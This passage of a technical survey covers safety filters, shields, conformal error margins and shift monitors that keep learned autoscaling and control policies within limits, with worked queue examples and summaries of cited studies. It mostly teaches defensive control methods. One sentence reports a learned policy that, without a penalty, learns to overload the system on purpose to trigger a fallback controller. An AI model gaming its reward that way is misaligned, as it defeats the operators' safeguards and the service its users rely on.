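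Suppose the backlog is 700, the running servers clear 500 requests per interval, and up to 500 arrive. The fallback controller starts every server, which raises capacity to 550 after two intervals. If the policy proposes cutting capacity to 400, the simulated backlog rises to 800, 900 and 1,000 and then falls by 50 per interval, so the filter allows the cut. If the policy proposes 350, the backlog rises to 850, 1,000 and 1,150, so the filter rejects the cut and runs the fallback controller. A predictive filter with the same information would instead raise the proposed 350 to 400. The cap rule, which looks only one interval ahead, would allow any capacity down to 200.

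For a queue, one simulation with arrivals at the envelope covers every case, because extra arrivals never make the queue shorter. Other plants may require many simulations, or bounds on all the paths that disturbances could produce.

### Shields for discrete actions

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as adding a server, removing one or doing nothing, its shield can be a table of the permitted actions in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) generates shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rules can do more than limit the state, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of forbidding a particular action in three consecutive states.

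To fill in the table, a program repeatedly deletes states that have no safe action. Suppose a policy can change the removal rate by at most 100 requests per interval, the new rate applies at once, and up to 500 requests arrive. With a backlog of 1,000 and a rate of 300, even raising the rate to 400 could take the backlog to 1,100, which exceeds the cap, so the program deletes this state in the first round. With a backlog of 800 and a rate of 200, raising the rate to 300 keeps the backlog within the cap but may lead to the state just deleted, so the second round deletes this state. The program stops when a round deletes nothing. In each remaining state, the shield permits the actions that can lead only to remaining states.

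The shield does not depend on how the policy works, but it requires at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The table also grows quickly with the number of queues. Ten queues with 11 backlog levels each have about 26 billion combined states.

The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any power line would be overloaded. When it rejects an action, it substitutes the safe action from a small prepared set that changes the fewest controls. On a small simulated grid, a learned policy ran for an average of 164 of 200 steps without the shield and 188 with it. Random actions with the shield lasted only 102 steps. A one-step check can allow an action that leaves no safe action to take next, which may explain why shielded runs also ended early.

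| Design | What it needs | Work in each interval | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | One-step model, invariant safe set | Small quadratic program | 28 µs at most for 2 state variables, 3.4 ms on average for 10 |
| Predictive filter | Multi-step model, error bounds, terminal set | Optimisation of a whole plan | About 6 ms for 6 state variables and 80 steps |
| Fallback test | Simulator, fallback controller, terminal set | One or more simulated runs | Depends on the simulator |
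| Discrete shield | Finite model of states and actions | Table lookup | Mostly spent in advance |

An autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds has time to run any of these filters. If its servers start slowly, the fallback test is the easiest to get right, because it handles the startup delay without an optimiser and needs only one simulated run for a queue.

### The certified operator for packet networks

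Bilal and colleagues have developed the most complete filter of this kind for queues. Their "certified operator" sits between a policy and the scheduler that decides which packets a network device sends next. It applies the cap rule, the drift condition and any service floors, and labels each interval as certified, infeasible, lacking an envelope, or lacking a bound on the backlog. If an action takes effect after a delay, the filter bounds the backlog at that later time, using the same method as for telemetry lag. If the bound is 740 instead of 700, the cap requires 240 removals instead of 200.

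Their safety theorem covers certified intervals in which arrivals stay within the envelope, the backlog bound is correct and the scheduler delivers the service that the filter assumes. If every queue starts such an interval below its cap, every queue also ends it below its cap. The queues therefore stay below their caps for as long as these conditions hold, whatever the policy proposes.

A second theorem concerns stability. If the drift condition holds in every interval, and arrivals and removals have upper limits, the long-run average backlog is finite. For one queue with threshold H, envelope A, maximum removals S and margin ε, the bound is

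average backlog ≤ H + [2HA + (A + S)²] / (2ε)

For the example, with H = 600, A = 500, S = 550 and ε = 20, the theorem's bound is about 43,000 requests. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound. A backlog below 600 can grow by at most 500 in one interval, and a backlog of 600 or more shrinks by at least 20, so a queue that starts below 1,100 stays below 1,100 even without a cap. The theorem proves that the queue is stable, but its bound is too loose to help in choosing a cap.

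Two more theorems extend the guarantees to networks whose devices announce traffic bounds to each other. For example, a device that removes 520 requests and forwards 60% of them announces a bound of 312. If traffic never returns to a device it has left, the safety and stability results hold for the whole network. If traffic can circulate, the small-gain condition ensures that the envelopes have exactly one consistent solution, and repeated calculation converges to it.

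The simulations ran three policies with and without the filter. One served queues in proportion to their backlog, one chose at random, and one deliberately starved some queues. The filter made little difference to delay or throughput for the first two, whose actions were already close to what it permits. Without the filter, the starving policy caused very long delays and a sharp loss of throughput. The filter shortened the delays and restored throughput consistently across random seeds. Some intervals were still infeasible, mainly because the requirements were too tight for the available capacity. None of the three was a trained policy, so the comparison does not show how often the filter would have to correct one after a workload shift.

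A separate test compared the filter with simple clipping, which adjusts actions by a rule of thumb without solving the optimisation problem. When measurements and actions were delayed, clipping and direct execution reacted late and crossed the limits earlier and for longer than the filter did. In another test, a poor policy prioritised bulk traffic over urgent traffic, and adding a service floor prevented this.

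Bilal and colleagues also deliberately violated the filter's assumptions. When they set the envelope too low, breaches became more common, fewer intervals had a valid guarantee, and delays grew. When they raised the load beyond capacity, the share of infeasible intervals rose sharply and the backlog grew, while throughput levelled off near capacity. The filter reported both problems but could not fix them. The paper presents most of these results as graphs, with few exact numbers.

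The filter's calculation took an average of 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512. The average for 512 queues is about a third of the one-millisecond control interval, and one calculation in twenty took more than half the interval. These times exclude the time needed to run the policy, read measurements and execute the action. The researchers did not record which processor they used.

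The larger limitation is that the whole network was a Python simulation that counted bytes, with no real packet scheduler or network card. The theorems apply to the mathematical model, and nobody has formally verified the software that turns the operator's settings into constraints and solves them.

### How a filter can trap the plant or make it oscillate

A filter can keep the plant safe and still stop it from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that would reach the target from anywhere without a filter. When such a controller pushes straight towards the boundary of the safe set, the filter can cancel the whole movement, leaving the plant at an unwanted equilibrium, where it stays.

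In one of their examples, the controller sets the velocity of a point in the plane. The target is (0, 0), and the safe set is a disc of radius 3.16 centred on (0, 2). At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the controller sets a velocity of (9, 3), directly away from the disc's centre, because its route to the target first swings outwards. The filter removes this outward velocity, so the point stops. This equilibrium is stable, so the filter traps nearby points as well.

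They prove that these equilibria lie only on the boundary and that their positions don't depend on the choice of barrier function, so adjusting s cannot remove them. An obstacle in the plane generally creates at least one. If that equilibrium is unstable, almost every path avoids it. Changing the controller can help, but they construct one obstacle for which every stabilising linear controller leaves a stable equilibrium on the boundary. No boundary equilibria arise if the safe set consists of all states where some quantity is below a limit and the controller already reduces that quantity everywhere, but then the filter never has to intervene.

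Filters can also create limit cycles. For plants with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that these cycles cannot occur if the barrier condition intervenes late enough. For plants with three, they give an example in which the state circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, although the controller alone would take it to the target. But this cycle is unstable, so a real plant would not keep circling. A small push along the surface would send the state either to a stable trap behind the obstacle or around the obstacle to the target.

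A queue can have a stable cycle of this kind. Suppose 450 requests arrive in every interval and the policy clears 450 plus half of any excess over a target backlog of 650. Without a filter, each deviation halves in every interval and the backlog settles at 650. With the drift condition from the first example, the filter requires 520 removals whenever the backlog is 600 or more, and the backlog settles into the sequence

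530, 590, 620, 550, 600

which repeats every five intervals. Above the threshold the filter shortens the queue, and below it the policy lets the queue grow again. Setting the policy's target well below 600 removes the cycle. So does replacing the drift condition with a barrier condition with s = 0.2, which requires only 430 removals at a backlog of 650 and so leaves the policy alone.

The filter can also hold a queue near its limit. If the policy always proposes 120 removals and the filter applies only the cap rule, the backlog settles at 950, where the rule requires 450 removals, the same as the number of arrivals. The backlog never crosses the cap, but every request waits almost as long as the limit allows. An operator should therefore log the intervention rate, the share of intervals in which the filter changes the policy's action, which would be 100% in this case.

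### Optimising the controller and the filter together

Since traps depend on both the controller and the filter, an engineer can adjust the two together. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) do this for linear plants with linear controllers in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They vary the controller's gains, the strictness of the barrier condition and the weights the filter uses to select a correction. In each round, they simulate the filtered loop from 512 starting points, measure how far each path stays from the target, and change the settings to reduce that distance. Every update must also leave a controller that stabilises the plant without the filter, so an engineer can stop after any round and still have a stabilising controller.

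The tests used a point moving in the plane. In a disc-shaped safe set, the original settings produced two unwanted equilibria, one of them stable, and optimisation removed both. With one round obstacle, optimisation removed the unwanted stable equilibrium and left an unstable one, which is the best possible result there. With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, it removed all three unwanted stable equilibria, and every simulated path then reached the target.

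These results come from sampled paths, so they don't prove that no trap remains. The method also doesn't yet cover neural policies or plants such as a queue, which cannot fall below zero. For an autoscaler, the engineer can still apply the main idea by simulating the policy and the filter together with constant arrivals from many starting backlogs. Testing the policy alone would miss the five-interval cycle, because the policy settles at its target without the filter.

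## Keeping the filter valid as the system drifts

A safety filter checks actions against a plant model and a workload envelope, and both go out of date. A software release may slow the servers, or demand may outgrow the envelope. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) call a filter "only as trustworthy as the dynamics model" inside it. The operator can widen the filter's margin to cover the model's recent errors, update the model, or try to keep the plant where the model is accurate.

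### From prediction error to a tighter limit

Take the smaller service again, with a backlog of 700 and a cap of 1,000. Suppose the filter uses a forecast of 450 arrivals instead of a declared envelope. If the forecast can be up to 40 requests too low, the filter must keep the predicted backlog at least 40 below the cap:

removals ≥ 700 + 450 + 40 − 1,000 = 190

Errors in the service model add to this. If the servers may clear 30 fewer requests than ordered, the filter must order 220 removals.

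When the state has several variables, the filter has to convert prediction error into a margin on the barrier function h. A prediction error of size 1 changes h by at most L, its Lipschitz constant, so requiring h(predicted) ≥ L × error ensures that the real h is not negative. For the queue, where h is the room left under the cap, L is 1. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter to cruise-control policies that must keep a gap of 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel. There h = gap − 3 − 1.5 × speed, so L = √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.80, and an error of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.18.

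### Conformal calibration with 99 errors

The largest possible error is often unknown, or so large that the filter would intervene constantly. Conformal prediction replaces it with an error that the model exceeds at a chosen rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, describes it as a way to bound a model's errors without any assumptions about the model. For the queue it takes four steps:

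1. Run the forecaster for 99 intervals that played no part in its training, and record each error, meaning actual arrivals minus forecast arrivals.
2. Choose a miss rate α, for example 10%.
3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th.
4. Add this error to the next forecast.

If the 90th error is 40 requests, the filter plans for 490 arrivals and requires 190 removals, as above. For a miss rate of 1%, it uses the 99th error, which is the largest. If that error is 85 requests, the filter requires 235 removals. For a miss rate below 1%, no finite margin is enough because the required position in the sorted list of errors exceeds 99. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 recorded errors.

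The method works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99. This holds even if the forecaster is poor, though the margin is then wide. Unlike an envelope based on a percentile of past arrivals, the margin doesn't have to cover a daily rise that the forecaster predicts correctly.

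At 15-second intervals, a 10% miss rate means 576 misses a day. Many are harmless because the policy often orders more removals than the minimum, but the method cannot replace a hard envelope. The method is also still rare in this field. *Right-sizing Recommendations (RSR)* (2026) reports that 6.3% of recent studies on predicting cloud workloads use it.

### Why a shift breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. A surge violates this by producing many large errors in a row, and lasting growth violates it by making new errors larger than old ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that if no event's probability differs by more than ε between the old and new error distributions, the margin covers the next error with probability at least 1 − α − ε. With α = 10% and ε = 20%, that is 70%. But ε is unknown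 before the shift, and they did not estimate it in their tests.

Changing the controller can also cause a shift, because a new margin leads to new actions, which can lead to states where the model's errors differ. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds the worst shift that each policy update can cause.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and adjust the miss rate after every prediction:

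next α = current α + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a hit raises α by 0.0005. In their tests on stock-market volatility, a fixed α missed far more often than intended for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's miss rate stayed near the target.

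They prove that, over T predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. This needs no assumption about the data. For the queue, starting at 10%, the share of misses over a day of 5,760 intervals must lie between about 7% and 13%. Over the first hour the same formula allows up to 85%.

The misses can also come all at once. Suppose the filter keeps a fixed set of 99 past errors and a surge produces errors larger than all of them. The filter misses 21 times in a row, over five minutes, before α falls low enough to make the margin infinite. With a step size ten times as large, three misses would be enough, but a few chance misses close together in ordinary traffic could then also make the margin infinite.

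With an infinite margin, the filter orders every available server. The rule counts that interval as a success even if the cluster is too small and the backlog passes the cap, because no number of arrivals can exceed an infinite limit. A long-run miss rate therefore measures how often arrivals exceed the forecast limit and does not guarantee safety at any particular step.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai accept this limit in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) and call their guarantee soft. Their filter takes a learned estimate of how safe each action is, subtracts an adaptive margin, and switches to a learned backup policy if the result is too low. It had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold in two simulated navigation tasks, but nothing certifies that the backup policy is safe.

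### Frozen cruise-control policies on changed cars

Zhou and colleagues tested margins of this kind on 12 cruise controllers, 11 of them learned, without retraining any. The simulated car was normal, 20% heavier, on a 3° slope, or heavier and on the slope with a weaker actuator. The car ahead either braked or drove in stop-and-go traffic. They ran each combination of controller, car condition and traffic from 25 starting points, for a total of 2,400 drives of up to 50 seconds. A drive counted as safe if the gap between the cars never fell below its limit.

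The filter had eight models of the car, with different masses, slopes and actuator strengths. It chose the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that kept h above the margin in all eight models. The margin was 0.092, calculated from 500 past errors at a miss rate of 10%. An adaptive version recalculated the margin every ten steps from the last 100 errors, never setting it below 0.092, and dropped models that had recently predicted badly.

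| Filter | Safe drives |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Barrier condition, one model | 74.4% |
| Conformal margin, fixed at 0.092 | 88.9% |
| Conformal margin, adaptive | 94.3% |
| Larger fixed margin, 0.45 | 95.3% |
| Barrier condition, all eight models | 99.0% |

No filtered drives ended in a collision, but 904 unfiltered drives did. In a separate test that changed only the margin, raising it from zero to 0.092 increased the share of safe drives by 4.5 percentage points. The evidence for adapting the margin is weaker. In another test, a fixed margin tuned on separate drives kept 162 of 180 drives safe, while the adaptive filter kept 158 safe. In the main comparison, the update rule of Gibbs and Candès kept 89.0% of drives safe, which was no better than the fixed margin of 0.092.

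The simplest robust filter, which applied a barrier condition to all eight models, did best. It probably braked earlier, since a barrier condition acts before the system gets close to the limit. It took 3.1 milliseconds per step and the adaptive filter took 2.4, a difference that would not matter to an autoscaler.

The most useful result for other systems is that the margin failed because the prediction model assumed the car ahead kept a constant speed. In a separate check on single steps, 97% of errors were within the margin of 0.092, but all 120 complete drives had at least one error outside it, and only 79% of those drives were safe. When the car ahead braked at 4 metres per second squared, its speed changed by 0.4 metres per second in a tenth of a second, four times the margin. About 97% of the errors outside the margin occurred while that car was changing speed. Adding its braking and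 acceleration to the model afterwards reduced the largest error to 0.0035.

### Spending a safety budget

A margin can also depend on how much risk the system has already taken. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each drive a risk budget, with risk measured by closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to limit the next action's risk, and lowers this limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy's action exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

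With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the first 50 steps use 2, the limit rises to 8/50 = 0.16. As long as every action respects its limit, no step uses more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the division never lowers the limit. The limit falls only through the traffic adjustment or after steps in which no available action met it.

Tomashevskiy tested one type of learned policy on simulated merging, highway driving, intersections and a racetrack, each under four degrees of change in traffic. The shield cut the average collision rate by 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction ranged from 84% at intersections to 96% on the racetrack.

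The tests compared the shielded policy only with the same policy unshielded, so a fixed limit might have done as well as the adaptive one. The four degrees of change also don't form a clear scale of difficulty. In the merging task, the unshielded policy had a collision rate of 0.100 in unchanging traffic and only 0.025 under the greatest change, where the shield reduced it to 0.020. The tests used few random seeds. The guarantee also assumes that an action within the limit always exists.

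A website's service target also sets a budget. If 95% of a month's requests must be fast, 5% may be slow. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoscaler that uses this budget. The autoscaler forecasts the peak requests per minute over the next five-minute window and multiplies the forecast by a conformal quantile of past ratios of actual to forecast peaks. If the forecast is 6,000 requests per minute and the quantile is 1.2, it provides capacity for 7,200. It then adjusts its target miss rate much as Gibbs and Candès do, but in response to slow requests instead of forecast misses. When slow requests use up the budget too quickly, it widens the margin.

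In simulations on five traces from Microsoft's Azure Functions, with two kinds of target at two levels each, this autoscaler met all 20 targets. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler met 16, missing all four on the burstiest trace. At the 95% latency target, 10% of that trace's requests were slow or failed under Kubernetes, compared with 4% under the new autoscaler, which used an average of 6.8 replicas instead of 4.3. On the other four traces, the new autoscaler used 11–20% fewer replicas than Kubernetes for the same target. On a real cluster, it met that target in all three runs of the bursty trace, while Kubernetes met it in none.

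The simulator drew each minute's slow requests from measured load curves, so no backlog carried over into the next minute. The Kubernetes autoscaler used one setting for all five traces, and it might have complied on the bursty trace with a setting chosen for that trace. Liu and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee compliance for every workload. A monthly budget also doesn't cap the backlog, since all the slow requests may come from a single afternoon.

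### What driving can show about queues

A controller can't influence arrivals in a queue, just as cruise control can't influence the car ahead, so the failure of the 0.092 margin should carry over to queues. A margin calibrated on calm traffic will not cover a surge, however many calm intervals the operator records.

These percentages do not apply to an autoscaler. A car's brakes limit how fast it can slow down, so a designer can calculate the worst error per step, but arrivals at a website can triple in one interval. The simulated car could brake at once, while new servers take time to start and a full cluster has none to add. The cruise-control filter had the exact state, whereas an autoscaler's readings are out of date. Each simulated drive ended after 50 seconds, but a queue carries its backlog into the next hour. The queue is easier to model, though, because the model is a single sum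 and most of the uncertainty is in two numbers, the arrivals and the work each server completes.

### Retuning the model online

A wider margin compensates for a model's errors without correcting them. If servers that used to clear 10 requests per interval now clear 8, the operator would do better to update the service rate in the model than to widen the margin.

AL-Sunni and colleagues score a set of candidate models by their prediction errors over the last few steps. Their filter then requires an action to be safe under every model that scores close to the best. Suppose the website needs to clear 800 requests, and the candidate models assume that each server clears 7, 8, 9 or 10. After the slowdown, 8 fits the recent data best. If 7 also scores well enough to stay in, the filter requires 115 servers; with 8 alone it would require 100. The guarantee holds if the retained models include one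 at least as pessimistic as the truth. It may fail just after a change, because 10 still fits the older data best. In simulation, a quadrotor with sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload reached its goal safely from every starting point, while the other adaptive and robust filters succeeded from between 0 and 88% of them.

A margin can also shrink as the model improves. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) tie the margin to the tracking error, so that the margin vanishes as the controller adapts. Their proof assumes that the unknown parameters stay constant, so it does not cover continual drift.

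In *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, Ramani and Tantawi (2026) retune a queueing model on real hardware. A language-model server produces text in rounds, and each round adds one token, a short piece of text, to every active answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an H100 processor, the queueing model's three parameters were a fixed time of 6.68 milliseconds per round, a computing time of 0.020 milliseconds per token, and 0.000055 milliseconds to read each stored token from memory.

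For prompts of 128 tokens and answers of 2,048, each active request adds about 0.085 milliseconds to a round. If users must get a new token every 13 milliseconds, a server can handle (13 − 6.68)/0.085 ≈ 74 requests at once. If other programs on the machine slowed memory reads by half, it could handle only about 54. An autoscaler still using the old parameters would then overload every server by more than a third.

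The controller refits all three model parameters each control cycle, about every 42 seconds, using a sliding window of recent measurements. It then chooses the fewest replicas that the model predicts will meet the latency targets for the wait before the first token and the time between tokens. Ramani and Tantawi raised the load fourfold and lowered it again over 44 minutes, in one scenario for each target. The controller missed a target in 7 of 127 cycles. An existing method that scales by throughput, without using latency targets, missed a target in 27 of 128 cycles, with 4% fewer replicas in one scenario and 28% fewer in the other. The existing method's worst average wait for a first token in any cycle was 7.8 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for the controller with the refitted model.

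The test did not include the same model with fixed parameters, so it cannot show how much the retuning contributed. Each method ran only once per scenario, and prompt and answer lengths stayed the same within a run, so the tuner had little drift to track. The model assumes Poisson arrivals and therefore underestimates waiting times when requests come in bursts. The tuner excludes cycles in which the servers were saturated, because the model's equations have no steady state under saturation, so data from overloads never updates the parameters. An operator could add a conformal margin to the retuned model's latency predictions, but would have to include bursts in the calibration data.

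### Staying near the training data

Another approach is to keep the plant in states where the learned components are accurate. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a function that measures how unlike the training data later states must become after each action.

A simpler filter would estimate the density P(s, a) of the training data at each state s and action a, and reject actions where that density is low. This filter checks only one step ahead. In the earlier case of slow-starting servers, a capacity of 400 requests per interval lets a backlog of 900 reach 1,100 whatever the policy does now. Suppose a backlog of 900 made up 1% of the training data and one of 1,100 made up 0.01%. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the simpler filter accepts the state at 900 and detects the problem only at 1,100, too late to prevent it.

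A Lyapunov density model G avoids this through two conditions. G(s, a) must be at least −log P(s, a), and after every action there must be a next action for which G is no higher. If the controller keeps G at or below −log c, the density never falls below c. To calculate G, a program starts from −log P and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), lowest G available in the next state }

In the example, this raises G at a backlog of 900 from 4.6 to 9.2, above the limit of 6.9 that corresponds to 0.1%, so the filter would have rejected the earlier decision to cut capacity to 400.

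Learned versions of G worked better than a one-step density filter in tests on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and glucose control. In Kang (2022), *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, the hopping robot fell over when the cutoff was too low and stood still when it was too high. The learned G can be wrong in unfamiliar states, which weakens the guarantee.

Such a density model could stop a policy from letting the queue grow beyond the lengths seen in training. But the theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and here it also depends on arrivals. If demand doubles, every available action leads to unfamiliar states, because none of them reduces the number of requests. The model could even do harm in a surge. If training never used more than 120 servers, the model would assign a low density to an order for 140 and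 reject the one action that keeps the backlog under its cap. An operator who combines a density model with a safety filter should therefore let the safety filter overrule the density model.

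## Detecting shift and switching to a fallback controller

A safety filter corrects a policy one action at a time. If the workload differs so much from the training data that the policy is no longer useful, the operator can switch entirely to a fallback controller. The operator has to decide what to monitor, how much evidence should trigger a switch, what the fallback controller should do, and when to switch back to the policy.

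### What to monitor

The most direct evidence of a shift is in the inputs. A monitor can compare recent arrivals with the training traces, as the second envelope described earlier does. But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad decision, so a monitor can also measure how uncertain the decision is. One way is to train several policies from different random starting weights and check whether they still choose similar actions. Another is to train several networks to estimate the total future reward that a single policy can expect from each state, and check whether the estimates agree. A monitor can also track outcomes such as backlog and latency, but these show harm only after it has begun.

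*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared input novelty with both kinds of disagreement. The comparison used Pensieve, a learned policy that picks the bitrate for each few seconds of a video. The fallback controller was a buffer rule, which picks the bitrate based on how much downloaded video is left to play. The score was the total of the bitrates minus penalties for pauses and for changes in bitrate.

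Rotman and colleagues used six datasets of network speeds. Two came from real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. They generated the other four by sampling speeds from two gamma distributions, a logistic distribution and an exponential distribution. Training on each dataset and testing on all six gives six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

Pensieve beat the buffer rule on all six datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one, but usually lost when tested on a different one. When trained on the Belgian data or on one of the gamma datasets, it lost nine of the ten tests on other datasets. In some cases it did much worse than a player that chose every bitrate at random.

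The novelty monitor computed the average and standard deviation of the last ten measured speeds and passed a series of these pairs to a classifier that had learned a boundary around the training data. It switched to the buffer rule after three consecutive results outside the boundary. Each disagreement monitor used five networks, discarded the two outputs furthest from the average, and measured how much the other three differed. It switched when this measure varied too much for several steps in a row.

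Any monitor can look safe if it switches constantly. To compare the three fairly, the researchers set the thresholds to give all three versions the same score on matched data. This score was higher than the buffer rule's but lower than plain Pensieve's, because the monitors sometimes switched unnecessarily.

On mismatched data, all three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and minimum scores. Input novelty had the highest average and minimum, while value disagreement had the highest single score. Policy disagreement had a slightly higher median than the others, but its average was below that of random choice and its minimum was far below the other two monitors'.

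Rotman and colleagues suggest that policy disagreement did badly because separately trained policies can all be good and still differ. For example, one autoscaler might run 105 servers with a short queue, and another 100 with a longer one. Since they disagree by five servers even on familiar workloads, the monitor's threshold must be above five, and it then misses disagreements of the same size caused by unfamiliar workloads. Value networks avoid this problem because they all estimate the reward of the same policy, so they share the same correct answer on familiar data.

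Input novelty also required the least training time. Its classifier trained in less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each extra policy. Input novelty is a sensible first choice for an autoscaler, though the evidence comes from one learned policy, one video and one fallback rule. The mismatch was present from the start of every test, so the results don't show how quickly a monitor would detect a change during operation.

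### How much evidence to require

Waiting for several alarms in a row before switching to the fallback controller prevents many unnecessary switches. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of normal intervals, independently of each other, it raises an average of 288 false alarms over a day's 5,760 intervals. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces wrong switches to less than one a day on average, but delays the response to a real shift by two intervals. Real monitors do worse because they often use overlapping windows of data, which makes false alarms cluster.

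Change-point detectors are a more general way to detect workload changes. A common type learns to predict the system's next state and reports a change when its predictions become poor. Hamadanian and colleagues tried one on traces from a production web service, using it to assign a separate learned policy to each type of workload. It created hundreds of policies with its default settings. Tuning reduced them to a reasonable number, but the detector still sorted the workloads badly.

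The detector failed differently on the two traces. In one, arrivals rose and fell smoothly, so there was no clear moment of change to detect. In the other, the load jumped between low and high faster than the detector's minimum time between changes, and the detector started new policies more or less at random. A simpler detector that used only the arrival rate and job size worked better. For an autoscaler, this favours monitoring arrivals and work per request directly over a general test for any change. In separate tests, the system tolerated a 10% error rate in detection.

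### Monitoring outcomes

Some fallback rules depend only on queue length. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes one such rule, called "training wheels". In the paper's simulation, a policy distributed requests among ten servers of different speeds and chose how long to wait before sending a duplicate of a slow request to another server. The policy kept learning as it ran. Whenever the longest queue exceeded 100 requests, a fallback controller took over and sent each request to the shortest queue.

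In the experiment, the workload changed three times without warning. The share of small requests increased, the arrival rate doubled, and the servers' speeds were shuffled. After each change, the policy soon pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback controller drained it. Queues stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds, whereas the system collapsed under the same policy without the fallback controller.

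The policy also received a penalty whenever the fallback controller was active. Without this penalty, an untrained policy would learn to overload the system to trigger the fallback controller, which earned better rewards than the policy's own random actions. Sending requests to the shortest queue drains the queues only if the servers have enough total capacity, a limit that applies to most fallback controllers.

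An outcome check can be slow, so *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022), from Microsoft researchers, combines it with earlier checks. *SOL* describes a framework for learned programs that manage the processors, power and memory of individual cloud servers. The framework discards impossible measurements, tests whether the model's recent predictions were good, gives each prediction an expiry time, and monitors the effect on customers' workloads. The part that takes actions runs separately from the model, so it can still apply a safe default if the model stalls.

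These checks were tested by deliberately causing failures on a single server. One program learned when to run processors faster than normal. When it was forced always to choose the highest speed, a disk-limited workload used 268% more power for no benefit. With the check on predictions, the increase was 18%. When the model was delayed for 30 seconds just as a workload went idle, expiry times cut the wasted power from 36% to 3%.

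Another program moved rarely used data to slower memory and had to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to be hard to learn, it met this target 66% of the time without checks and 90% with them. Used alone, the outcome check took several minutes to correct one violation that the check on predictions prevented. These tests used artificial faults, so they don't show how often the checks would fire, or fail to fire, in a working data centre.

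In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a more general version for operating systems. A developer writes a guardrail, which pairs a property to check with an action to take if the property fails. The property may concern the policy's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system, such as "no task waits more than 100 milliseconds". The action may be to log the problem, switch to a fallback controller, retrain the policy or stop less important tasks.

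Saxena and colleagues demonstrated a guardrail on LinnOS, which uses a neural network to predict slow reads from solid-state drives and sends those reads to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checked how often a wrong prediction had sent a read to a slow drive, and it turned the network off if the rate exceeded 5%. Average latency then fell. They also warn that guardrails can work against each other. On an autoscaler, one guardrail might add servers whenever latency is high and another remove them whenever spending is high, so the system would alternate between high latency and high spending.

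### When the switch comes too late

Switching to the fallback controller helps only if the plant is still in a recoverable state. The smaller service described earlier has a backlog cap of 1,000 requests and up to 500 arrivals per interval, and its fallback controller raises capacity to 550 after two intervals. If the policy has let capacity fall to 400, the backlog can grow by 100 in each of the two intervals before the new servers are ready, so the state is recoverable only if the backlog is at most 800 at the time of the switch. If capacity has fallen to 300, the limit is 600.

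Telemetry lag and alarms that wait for repeated bad readings leave even less room. Suppose readings are two intervals old and the monitor waits for three bad ones in a row. The switch then comes four intervals after the moment the first bad reading describes. At a capacity of 400, the backlog can grow by 400 in that time and by another 200 while servers start, so the first bad reading must come at a backlog of 400 or less to stay within the cap of 1,000. If one bad reading were enough, the limit would be 600. An alarm at 700 would be too late in both cases.

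The operator can avoid relying on the monitor for this by running the fallback test described earlier, which simulates a handover before allowing each action. The monitor then only has to assess whether the policy is still useful, so it can wait for several alarms.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some overloads, called metastable failures, continue after the surge that caused them has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which a trigger pushes the system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there.

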